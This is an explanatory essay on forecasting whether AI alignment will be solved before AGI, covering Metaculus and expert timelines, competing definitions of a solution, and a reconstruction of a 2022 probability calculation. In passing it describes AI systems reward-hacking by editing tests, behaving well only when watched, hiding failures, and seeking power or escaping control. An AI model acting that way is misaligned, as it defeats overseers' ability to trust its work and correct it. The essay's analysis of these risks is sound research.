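# When AI alignment might be solved, and whether that comes before AGI

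## Two dates and how they are forecast

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many people who study AI risk care which comes first, because a company that builds AGI before anyone has solved alignment will be running a system as capable as its staff without knowing what that system is trying to do. The probability that alignment comes first depends on both dates, but forecasters have published many dates for AGI and hardly any for alignment.

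### The terms

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding outputs that score well, so the system can end up pursuing an unintended goal that happened to earn the same score. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, observes that many current systems already "reward-hack", meaning they collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding system may get a failing test to pass by editing the test. People can catch this while they still understand the work, but alignment has to hold after they no longer do. Alexander sees reasons to expect that it will and reasons to doubt it. Value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so training could easily produce different values. But language models already seem to know human values rather well, which gives training something to draw on.

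The control problem is the wider problem of keeping advanced AI safe by any means, whether by aligning the system or by limiting what it can do. For example, engineers might cut a system off from the internet or have a person approve each action before it takes effect. If that worked, they would control the system for as long as the restrictions held, but they would not have aligned it.

The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of a program that plays chess at championship level but cannot play checkers. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing take it for a human. For decades, passing seemed nearly impossible. No single test has replaced Turing's, so each forecaster sets their own standard for AGI, and a forecast date means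 little unless the reader knows which standard the forecaster used.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. Alexander distinguishes two levels. At the lower level, AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. At the higher level, an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year. Some forecasters expect superintelligence soon after AGI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

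### Reading a forecast of a date

People in the field use "AGI timeline" to mean a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. For example, a forecaster could write one outcome on each of twenty tickets and give each ticket a one in twenty chance of being right. Suppose she writes the years 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2046, 2055, 2070 and 2110 on nineteen tickets, and "never" on the last. Together, the twenty tickets are her AGI timeline.

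The cumulative probability by a given year is the share of tickets up to the end of that year.

| By the end of | Tickets | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5 | 25% |
| 2032 | 10 | 50% |
| 2035 | 13 | 65% |
| 2040 | 15 | 75% |
| 2070 | 18 | 90% |
| 2110 | 19 | 95% |

Her median is 2032, the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. She considers each year from 2028 to 2031 more likely than 2032, since each of them has two tickets and 2032 has one. Her middle 50% runs from 2029, when her probability that AGI has arrived reaches 25%, to 2040, when it reaches 75%. Some forecasters report the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, which for her are 2028 and 2070.

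Ten tickets fall within the six years up to 2032, and the other ten are spread over most of a century and beyond. Nearly all forecasts of this kind have a long right tail like this, because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but nothing limits how late it can be. The late dates pull the mean of the nineteen dated tickets to about 2040, well past the median, and the mean has to leave out the ticket that reads "never". The median is a good figure to report because very late dates barely affect it and it can count "never" as later than any date.

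The median also depends on whether the question rules out "never". If someone asks her when AGI will arrive *assuming it arrives before 2100*, she sets aside two tickets, 2110 and "never", and reaches half of the remaining eighteen in 2031. Her median has moved a year earlier, though her beliefs haven't changed. The shift would be larger for a forecaster with five "never" tickets.

### Where AGI forecasts stand in late 2026

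Metaculus, an online platform that pools the forecasts of anyone who registers, runs two questions on the date of AGI. Both have resolution criteria, the written rules by which someone later judges the answer. The easier question concerns "weakly general AI", or weak AGI. Its older wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one unified system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

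- pass a Turing test of the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

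The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Among other things, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine, and must physically assemble a model car. The prediction market Manifold copied these criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

In a Metaculus list dated 26 October 2026, the community's median forecast was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the first general AI. Another listing dates the same figures to July, so they may be a few months older. The lower quartile for weak AGI was September 2026, which had already passed. A past date can still be correct, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if it is judged to qualify later. Some forecasters may also not have updated their predictions.

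Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on other questions) when AGI would arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts' median was 2050. The institute's own account, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), adds that this median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only at some later date.

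The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which gives a separate distribution for each author.

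One of their methods is simple enough to follow by hand. Let *u* be the "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u*₀ today, the doubling time is *d*, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs are *u*₀ = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20. The fraction is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by the research group METR, as something like a lower bound, whereas Anthropic's survey of its own staff gave an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. Much of the spread in these forecasts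 comes from disagreement about the present uplift.

In November the group moved its dates again. METR had reported on the 5th that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models themselves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given that result less than a 4% chance. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

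It is hard to know how much to rely on this, because outsiders cannot check the number that moved the forecast most. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. METR itself would not have been surprised by any speed-up factor between 1.3 and 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

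| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI | September 2027 | Middle 50%: September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | Middle 50%: March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Middle 50%: 2027 to 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
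| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Middle 80%: January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | Middle 80%: January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Middle 80%: June 2027 to October 2070 |

Differences in definition explain part of the range from 2027 to 2050. The two Metaculus questions give the fairest measure of their effect, since one platform runs both and many of the same people presumably answer them. Raising the bar from weak AGI to the first general AI makes the median a little over three years later and the upper quartile almost seven years later. Definitions cannot explain all of the remaining distance to 2050, because the institute asked different people, and asked them in spring, before METR's report. Forecasters also disagree when they share a definition. Kokotajlo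 and Lifland are forecasting the same Automated Coder, but their medians are about two years apart and their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, which the Metaculus questions do not. A pause would push the actual dates later without showing that the AI Futures forecasts were wrong.

A forecast of AGI is hard to debate if it doesn't define AGI. Lee's example is the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, who grades his own predictions every year. His last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", and he does not say what would count as AGI.

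The medians have also moved a great deal, and not always in the same direction. The Decoder reported in about 2023 that the Metaculus median for weak AGI was January 2026, which has now passed, down from October 2042 a year earlier and from 2050 in early 2020. In August 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027, and on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) it was July 2032. Since then the median for weak AGI has moved some months later, and the median for the first general AI has moved more than a year and a half earlier. Forecasters on the same two pages gave a 2.3% chance that weak AGI arrives after 2200 and a 1.4% chance that the first general AI arrives after 2199. If weak AGI is the easier target, it should be the less likely of the two to arrive that late. Perhaps some forecasters doubt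 that anyone will ever run the weak-AGI tests as written, with that limit on SAT exams in the training data.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2050 forecast, but an 18-month record can't settle which forecasters to trust on a question about decades.

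### The date without a forecast

An alignment timeline, like an AGI timeline, would assign probabilities to the years in which the problem might be solved and to the possibility that it never is. Almost nobody has made one. A 2022 calculation, among the few attempts to compare the two dates, gave a 59% chance that alignment would be solved before AGI arrived.

Alexander's essay forecasts AGI in more detail than it forecasts alignment. He gives quartiles for when AGI will arrive, how long it will take to spread through the economy, and how long after AGI each of his two levels of superintelligence will follow. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, and he sketches a scenario in which AI systems do much of the alignment research, but he offers no distribution for when alignment will be solved. Lifland and colleagues use half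 a dozen methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, then judge in one sentence that companies "are not on track to align" it. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 92 people gives a 0.5% probability that mind uploading happens before AGI.

This is partly because people who forecast AGI can extrapolate from trends. They can measure how much AI speeds up coding, how much revenue AI companies earn and how long a task an AI can complete, along with how fast each is growing. They disagree about what point on these trends corresponds to AGI. Researchers have no comparable trend for alignment, and they don't agree on what would count as solving it.

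## What would count as solving alignment

Forecasters can put dates on AGI because they can write tests for it, however imperfect. Metaculus' weak-AGI question, for example, requires a system to reach a certain SAT score. Nobody can write a comparable test for alignment yet, because it would have to show how a method will perform on systems more capable than any that exist. Forecasters have instead used observable events, such as a company's announcement or a survey of specialists, which can occur without a solution or fail to occur after one is found.

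Two imaginary methods help show where each definition goes wrong. In the first, the "outgrown method", a company trains its models by having people rate their answers. Every model so far has behaved well, but the method will fail on superintelligence. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* explains that present methods rely on human supervision, which fails once a model's work is too advanced for its supervisors to judge. In the second, the "rejected method", an obscure researcher publishes a method that would align a superintelligence, but specialists dismiss it as implausible.

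A good definition of solving alignment would exclude methods that AI systems eventually outgrow and include sound methods that researchers mistakenly reject. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) argues that accepting a method that unexpectedly fails is far worse than rejecting one that would work, because Worley expects most outcomes to be close to either total success or existential catastrophe. This holds if researchers would find another sound method in time, but if the rejected method was the only one available, rejecting it could be just as harmful.

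### A solution that people credit

Metaculus question 6509 is *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* A Metaculus contest essay from April 2022, *AI safety and timelines*, confirms that the question covers restrictions on an AI as well as alignment. The essay treats the forecast as a prediction of whether people will credibly consider the problem solved.

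The outgrown method could therefore produce a "Yes", because there will probably be no superintelligence to test it on when weak AGI arrives. Critics would have arguments against the method but no failure to point to. The rejected method would produce a "No", because hardly anyone believes it works.

Restrictions could also produce a "Yes" without any progress on alignment. The essay's author thinks they might be enough for systems of relatively low intelligence but are probably not safe in the long run. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "control" more narrowly, to mean people's power over the AI, and ranks the ways humanity could fail. The worst is losing control of an unaligned AI, followed by keeping control of an unaligned AI. Losing control of an aligned AI is the least bad, because its behaviour would still promote human welfare. A "Yes" that resulted from restrictions alone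 could therefore coincide with the second-worst of these outcomes.

The deadline causes a different problem, because the question resolves "No" if someone solves the control problem after AGI but before superintelligence. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that the gap between the two would last less than about six months, and roughly a one in four chance that it would last more than 27 months. A solution found during a long gap could come in time for the systems that worry people most and still count as too late. So a forecaster who gives a low probability may be pessimistic about alignment, or may expect weak AGI very soon.

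### An announcement by a developer

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years. That month, the Metaculus user NMorrison (2023) asked in question 17728, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, whether the company would claim success by 30 June 2027. This question is much easier to judge than question 6509 because anyone can check whether a company has made a statement.

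An honest company could announce the outgrown method after testing it on every model it has. It would announce the rejected method only if its own staff disagreed with the other specialists. If a university or a rival company solved the problem, OpenAI might have nothing to announce.

OpenAI could say it had solved the "core" challenges of alignment while leaving years of engineering for later. The Manifold market *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence* sets a stricter standard. OpenAI must claim that a superintelligence it began training today, using only its current methods, would be safe and aligned. Saying that it expects to have the methods in time would not count.

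A companion market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* a superintelligence, covers an admission of failure after 2027. An informal remark by a senior leader is enough if other leaders don't contest it, and "we need a few more years" counts as an admission. In one copy of these markets, the prices were 21% for the claim and 23% for the admission, which implies at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement, though few people had traded.

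Other markets don't require a solution to alignment. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* could have resolved "Yes" even if OpenAI kept the technical details secret, as long as it officially announced a breakthrough and gave evidence, such as a live demonstration. The market's creator admitted that "significant breakthrough" was subjective and promised not to bet. It resolved "No". *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* resolves when Anthropic expresses more than about 80% confidence that the problem is easy, intermediate or very hard. Such a statement would be informative, since the company sees its own models up close, but it would not show that anyone had solved alignment.

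### The judgement of specialists

Apart Research, an AI safety group, proposed putting the question to a panel. Its 2022 post *Safety timelines*, the source of the 59% calculation, imagines 15 recognized experts who assess a proposed solution. Each gives a probability that transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) would increase human flourishing if developers used the proposal. They assume that someone releases the AI within five years and that no malicious person interferes. The proposal passes if

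(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*₁₅) / 15 ≥ *X*,

where *P*₁ is the first expert's probability, *P*₂ the second's, and so on, and *X* is 75%, 85% or 95%.

The choice of *X* determines how much the experts can disagree and still pass a proposal. At 75%, three experts could be certain of failure and the proposal would still pass, as long as the other twelve averaged 94%. At 95%, a single expert who gives less than 25% can block the proposal even if the other fourteen are certain it will work. A higher threshold makes it harder for the outgrown method to pass, but it also lets one stubborn expert veto a sound method.

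Averaging corrects individual mistakes better than shared ones. All fifteen experts will have read many of the same papers and studied the same models, so they could all miss the same flaw. The panel still has an advantage over a record of good behaviour, because its members have to predict what the method will do on future systems. An expert who thinks the raters will soon be unable to judge the systems' work can give a method that relies on them a low number, even if it works well today.

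Metaculus question 31707, *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient* (2025), measures a share of experts. To get a date for solving alignment, someone would have to repeat the survey every year and decide in advance what share counts as a solution. An expert could also call the techniques of 2029 sufficient for the models of 2029 while expecting to need better techniques later.

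Forecasters have tried other kinds of judge. *Long list of AI questions* refers questions without an objective test to a "resolution council", whose best estimate settles the answer. The Manifold market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities* depends on whether leading researchers and leading AIs agree on a clear plan one year after AGI. Its creator intends to decide mainly by asking three leading AI systems. Those systems would be giving evidence about themselves, which might be unreliable if they were misaligned.

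### Safe use of a superintelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution by what people manage to do with a superintelligence, whoever believes in the method. He requires four things:

- **Safety.** People avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits.** People gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases, whether or not they choose to use them.
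- **Creation.** Someone builds superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation.** People become able to get the agents' main useful abilities out of them safely, at the level the agents would reach if they were trying their best.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding or handling it. Humanity avoids the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, as is the case now. It handles the problem if someone builds them and stays safe, but can use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive environments. He leaves open how much a solution depends on the AI's motives, so his definition covers part of the wider control problem.

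Carlsmith's definition of a solution is also weaker than it may sound. A solution doesn't have to work for the most powerful AI possible, or be cheap enough for a developer to keep up with reckless competitors. The AI doesn't need to share all the values people would endorse on reflection. A company can also count as having solved the problem even if it does so too late, when another company's rogue AI is already loose. Carlsmith accepts these limits because he mainly wants safe superintelligent help with the next steps. Those steps might include learning from the AI that nobody knows how to go further safely.

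This definition excludes the outgrown method, which would fail on Safety or Elicitation once someone tried it on a superintelligence. It includes the rejected method only after someone has used it. But the definition can't be used as written to ask whether alignment comes before AGI, because Creation requires superintelligent agents. If those arrive after AGI, as most forecasters assume, alignment comes second by definition.

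A forecaster who wants to compare the dates of solving alignment and reaching AGI has to count alignment as solved in the first year when people have a method that would achieve Safety and Elicitation if a developer used it. The rejected method would count from the day its author worked it out. However, nobody could confirm the date until much later.

### True, believed and deployed solutions

These definitions give different answers partly because they refer to different dates. The true date is when a method that would work first exists. The believed date is when the relevant people accept some method as a solution, rightly or wrongly. The deployment date is when developers of the most capable systems start using a method that works.

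Suppose AGI arrives in 2033. A researcher publishes a sound method in 2030, specialists accept it in 2032, and companies build it into their systems in 2035. Both the true date and the believed date come before AGI, but the company that builds the first AGI does so without the method. Suppose instead that specialists accept the outgrown method in 2029, companies adopt it in 2030, and nobody finds a sound one until 2041. The believed date then comes four years before AGI, and the true date eight years after.

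| Definition | Outgrown method | Rejected method | Date it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 6509 | Yes, if people credit it | No | Believed |
| OpenAI's announcement | Yes, if OpenAI trusts it | Only if OpenAI trusts it | Believed, by one company |
| Panel of 15 | Yes, if the panel misses the flaw | No | Believed, by specialists |
| Carlsmith's definition | No | Only once someone uses it | Deployed |
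| Carlsmith's definition, made hypothetical | No | Yes | True |

Any definition that a forecasting platform could settle before superintelligence arrives gives the date when people believe alignment is solved, and they could be wrong. *Safety timelines* partly allows for this by giving a solution only a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing. The deployment date is the best guide to whether the first AGI will be safe, but it can differ from one company to the next.

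### When the decisive test cannot be repeated

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think people could believe alignment is solved centuries before it actually is. They argue this on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

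Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists often agree on a false theory first and give it up when the evidence becomes overwhelming. Most astronomers, for example, rejected Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun until Galileo's telescope showed moons going around Jupiter. In their view, the overwhelming evidence for alignment would be the behaviour of a superintelligence. If the accepted theory is wrong, that superintelligence kills everyone, and nobody is left to find a better theory. They therefore expect that a hundred years would probably be enough to solve alignment with unlimited retries, but that without any retries, even three hundred years of work would very likely end in the wrong answer.

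If they are right, a forecaster can't estimate the true date just by adding up years of research. Extra years would make a false theory more detailed and more widely accepted without exposing its flaw.

The usual reply is that developers build a series of models between today's and superintelligence, and can study how each one fails. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is optimistic for this reason, arguing that real science on alignment becomes possible as models advance. A commenter on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* also expects work with successive AI systems to speed up alignment research dramatically, because researchers get more than one try at the difficult problems. Carlsmith adds that humans don't need to plan now for the most powerful AI, because they could get help from the first superintelligences. He doesn't assume that people will be unable to correct those systems or shut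 them down.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still applies to any step at which a failure would be irreversible, so the overall risk depends heavily on how many such steps there are. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of carrying over from each generation of models to the next, and developers go through ten such transitions. If no failure could be corrected, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If developers could notice and repair failures in the first seven, only the last three would have to work the first time, and the chance would be 0.9³, or about 73%. These figures treat the transitions as independent, which is a simplification.

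The disagreement is therefore about whether early failures resemble the dangerous ones. The reply works if misaligned models show detectable signs of misalignment while they are still too weak to take over, and if developers fix the cause. It fails if training produces a model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test, or if AI systems design much more capable successors faster than people can study them. A system might also learn to build a successor before it learns to align one, because researchers can check a successor's abilities more easily than its honesty.

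Better tools for seeing inside AI systems might make a reliable test for misalignment possible. A commenter on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* thinks these tools would probably have to be far ahead of today's, and that such a test may be very hard to develop before AGI. The same tools would help researchers solve alignment, so the test and the solution might arrive at about the same time.

### If no solution exists

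Some researchers suspect that the true date is "never". A forecaster can include this view without settling the argument, by giving "never" a probability, as with the AGI tickets. Let *n* be the probability that nobody ever solves alignment, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that someone solves it by year *t*, assuming that someone does eventually. Then

P(solved by *t*) = (1 − *n*) × *F*(*t*).

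For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that if anyone ever solves alignment, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2060. If she gives "never" 30%, her actual probabilities are 35% by 2040 and 56% by 2060, so her median falls between those years. If she gives "never" 60%, her probability can't exceed 40% for any date, so she has no median year. Her probability that alignment is solved before AGI can't exceed 40% either, even if she expects AGI to take centuries.

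Part of *n* is the chance that a solution exists but nobody finds it, perhaps because a misaligned AI takes over first. The rest is the chance that no solution exists. The main reason to take that possibility seriously is that an AI could be much more intelligent than the people trying to control it. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who say that controlling such a system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they add that people choose the system's goals when they design it, and that a system whose only goal is to help has no reason to escape.

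Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider prediction a more fundamental problem than alignment. People may be unable to predict the actions of an AI more intelligent than they are, and then they couldn't predict the results of building AGI. This would make a solution to alignment harder to verify, but it may not rule one out. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, because they know its aim. Alignment might need only this looser kind of prediction, though a wish to help people is much harder to specify than checkmate.

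Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible. In his experience, people usually either solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it has no solution. Early failures without such a proof are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. If the clean versions of alignment turned out to be impossible, he would expect the remaining problem to be messier and take more concerted effort, but to consist mostly of a long list of fairly easy tasks.

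Christiano contrasts his view with MIRI's, which is that "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of an AGI built with roughly today's techniques, is probably impossible. A person could agree with MIRI and still expect someone to align a different kind of AI. The probability that alignment is never solved also depends on what counts as solving it. A method that works on the first superintelligences may exist even if none works on every more powerful successor. A forecaster could reasonably give "never" 10% on Carlsmith's definition and 50% on a stricter one that requires the method to work on every successor.

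### Asking about the outcome instead

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that "solving the alignment problem" may not be a clear way to describe the goal. He compares it to asking whether engineers will solve "the rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the moon, when the interesting question is whether the rocket gets there. He also doubts that the goal is necessarily to align the first AGI, and suggests it might be better to ask what proportion of the resources that AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

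Metaculus has outcome questions of this kind, including *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI*. Another, from the same series as *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. These questions don't need a definition of "solved", but they don't isolate alignment. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with its user and could still make the transition a bad one. Forecasters also could not be scored on the extinction question if humans did go extinct.

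Another way to take up Shlegeris's point is to ask how likely AGI would be to turn out aligned if a developer built it in a given year with the methods then in use. The answer is a curve instead of a date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2032 and 20% in 2040, and thinks it would be aligned with probability 60%, 75% and 90% in those years. Her overall probability that the first AGI is aligned is

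0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 70.5%.

She never had to name a year in which alignment went from unsolved to solved. This suits a field in which methods improve gradually and none is guaranteed to work. She can also give the outgrown method whatever value she thinks it has in each year, instead of all or nothing.

The rocket comparison leaves out that engineers must decide before a launch whether their guidance system is good enough. An AI company faces a similar decision about its next model. It could set a threshold on the curve, such as 95%, and treat the year when the curve crosses it as the alignment date. But only the point for the year when AGI arrives will ever be tested, and even then a misaligned system might hide its failure for a while.

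## Calculating the probability that alignment comes first

Anyone with probability distributions for the date alignment is solved and the date AGI arrives can calculate how likely alignment is to come first. Apart Research did this in September 2022 and got 59%. The group offered the figure as an illustration, but the method works for any pair of forecasts, and reconstructing the calculation shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

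### The 2022 calculation

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety. Their combined estimate for when AGI would arrive came close to the Metaculus forecast. They then tried to estimate when alignment would be solved. Very few of them had ever worked out a date, and those who gave one ended up at 2037, 15 years away.

Apart Research turned this into a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years. This puts about two thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047, and about 95% between 2017 and 2057. The group said it chose the curve only for illustration. When a reader asked how to interpret the results, the group replied that 2037 was a naive estimate, that a precise prediction would need forecasts from many more people, and that the real distribution would probably be a mixture of several curves.

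A computer simulation then drew one alignment date from the bell curve and one AGI date from the Metaculus forecast, checked which was earlier, and repeated this many times. For example, if it drew 2031 for alignment and 2045 for AGI, alignment came first. Alignment came first in 58.73% of the pairs.

The two decimal places come from counting draws and don't reflect how much anyone knew. The alignment date was a guess by a few people at one meeting. Metaculus forecasters had been much less hopeful that April, giving a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI.

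### How the result can exceed one half

The research organisation Epoch AI recorded the Metaculus forecast for the harder AGI question on 11 October 2022, three weeks after Apart Research published its result. Forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 29% by 2030, 50% by 2039, 63% by 2050, 83% by 2100 and 90% by 2193.

Apart Research published only the total, but these figures allow a rough reconstruction. For each period, the table below multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that alignment has already been solved, according to the 2037 curve. It assumes that AGI dates are spread evenly within each period.

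| AGI arrives | Chance of this | Chance that alignment came first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2025 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 19% | 17% | 3% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 21% | 40% | 8% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 13% | 76% | 10% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| After 2100 or never | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 59% |

The total matches the published figure. It exceeds one half partly because the AGI median is two years later than the alignment median. If the later half of the AGI forecast had mirrored the earlier half, this two-year gap would have made the probability that alignment comes first about 55%.

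The remaining four points or so come from the long right tail of the AGI forecast, which the bell curve for alignment lacks. Alignment comes first only about a quarter of the time when AGI arrives before 2039, but about 93% of the time when AGI arrives later, because many of those later dates come after nearly all of the bell curve's probability.

More than three fifths of the 59% therefore comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives after 2050 or never, so it offers little reassurance to someone who expects AGI within ten years. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, the same alignment curve would give a 24% chance that alignment comes first.

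### Which AGI forecast went into it

Apart Research labelled its AGI input "weak AGI", the easier of Metaculus's two questions, but the result doesn't fit that label. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post, recorded the weak-AGI median at intervals through the year. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median for the harder question was 2040 in October.

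| Reading in 2022 | Median for weak AGI |
|---|---|
| 10 April | 2037 |
| 19 April | November 2032 |
| 19 June | January 2029 |
| 3 July | March 2029 |
| 31 October | 2028 |
| 9 December | October 2027 |

Suppose the median AGI date was still March 2029 when Apart Research published in September 2022. Half of the AGI dates would then fall between those two months. If they are spread evenly, alignment comes before them about 14% of the time, which adds 7 percentage points to the probability that alignment comes first. The later half would add 50 points if alignment always came first, and less otherwise. The total therefore can't exceed about 57%, and a realistic figure would be well below that.

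Apart Research may have drawn from the harder question and mislabelled it, or it may have used an old copy of the weak-AGI forecast. The April median of 2037, with a similarly long tail, would give a similar result. Either way, 59% is not the probability of alignment coming before weak AGI implied by that September's forecasts.

A few months' difference in the data could matter this much because the forecast was moving fast. Metaculus's April median of 2037 was already six years earlier than the median when work on that essay began. On the afternoon of 19 April, the median moved from November to June 2032 in less than three hours.

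The AGI forecast moved earlier than forecasters had predicted. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict what the AGI forecast would be two years later. Their median answer was May 2035, with a middle 50% of May 2031 to October 2040. The forecast turned out to be June 2030. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) fitted a line to the predictions from 2022 onwards and found that the expected date was moving 16 years closer per calendar year. Extending the line gave an AGI arrival date of 31 October 2023.

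### A formula for two independent dates

If both forecasts are bell curves, nobody needs a simulation. Let the alignment date have median *a* and standard deviation *s*, and let the AGI date have median *g* and standard deviation *r*. If the dates are independent, the gap between them (the AGI date minus the alignment date) also follows a bell curve. Its median is *g* − *a*, and its standard deviation is √(*s*² + *r*²). Alignment comes first when the gap is positive, so

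P(alignment first) = Φ[(*g* − *a*) / √(*s*² + *r*²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle. A spreadsheet will calculate it.

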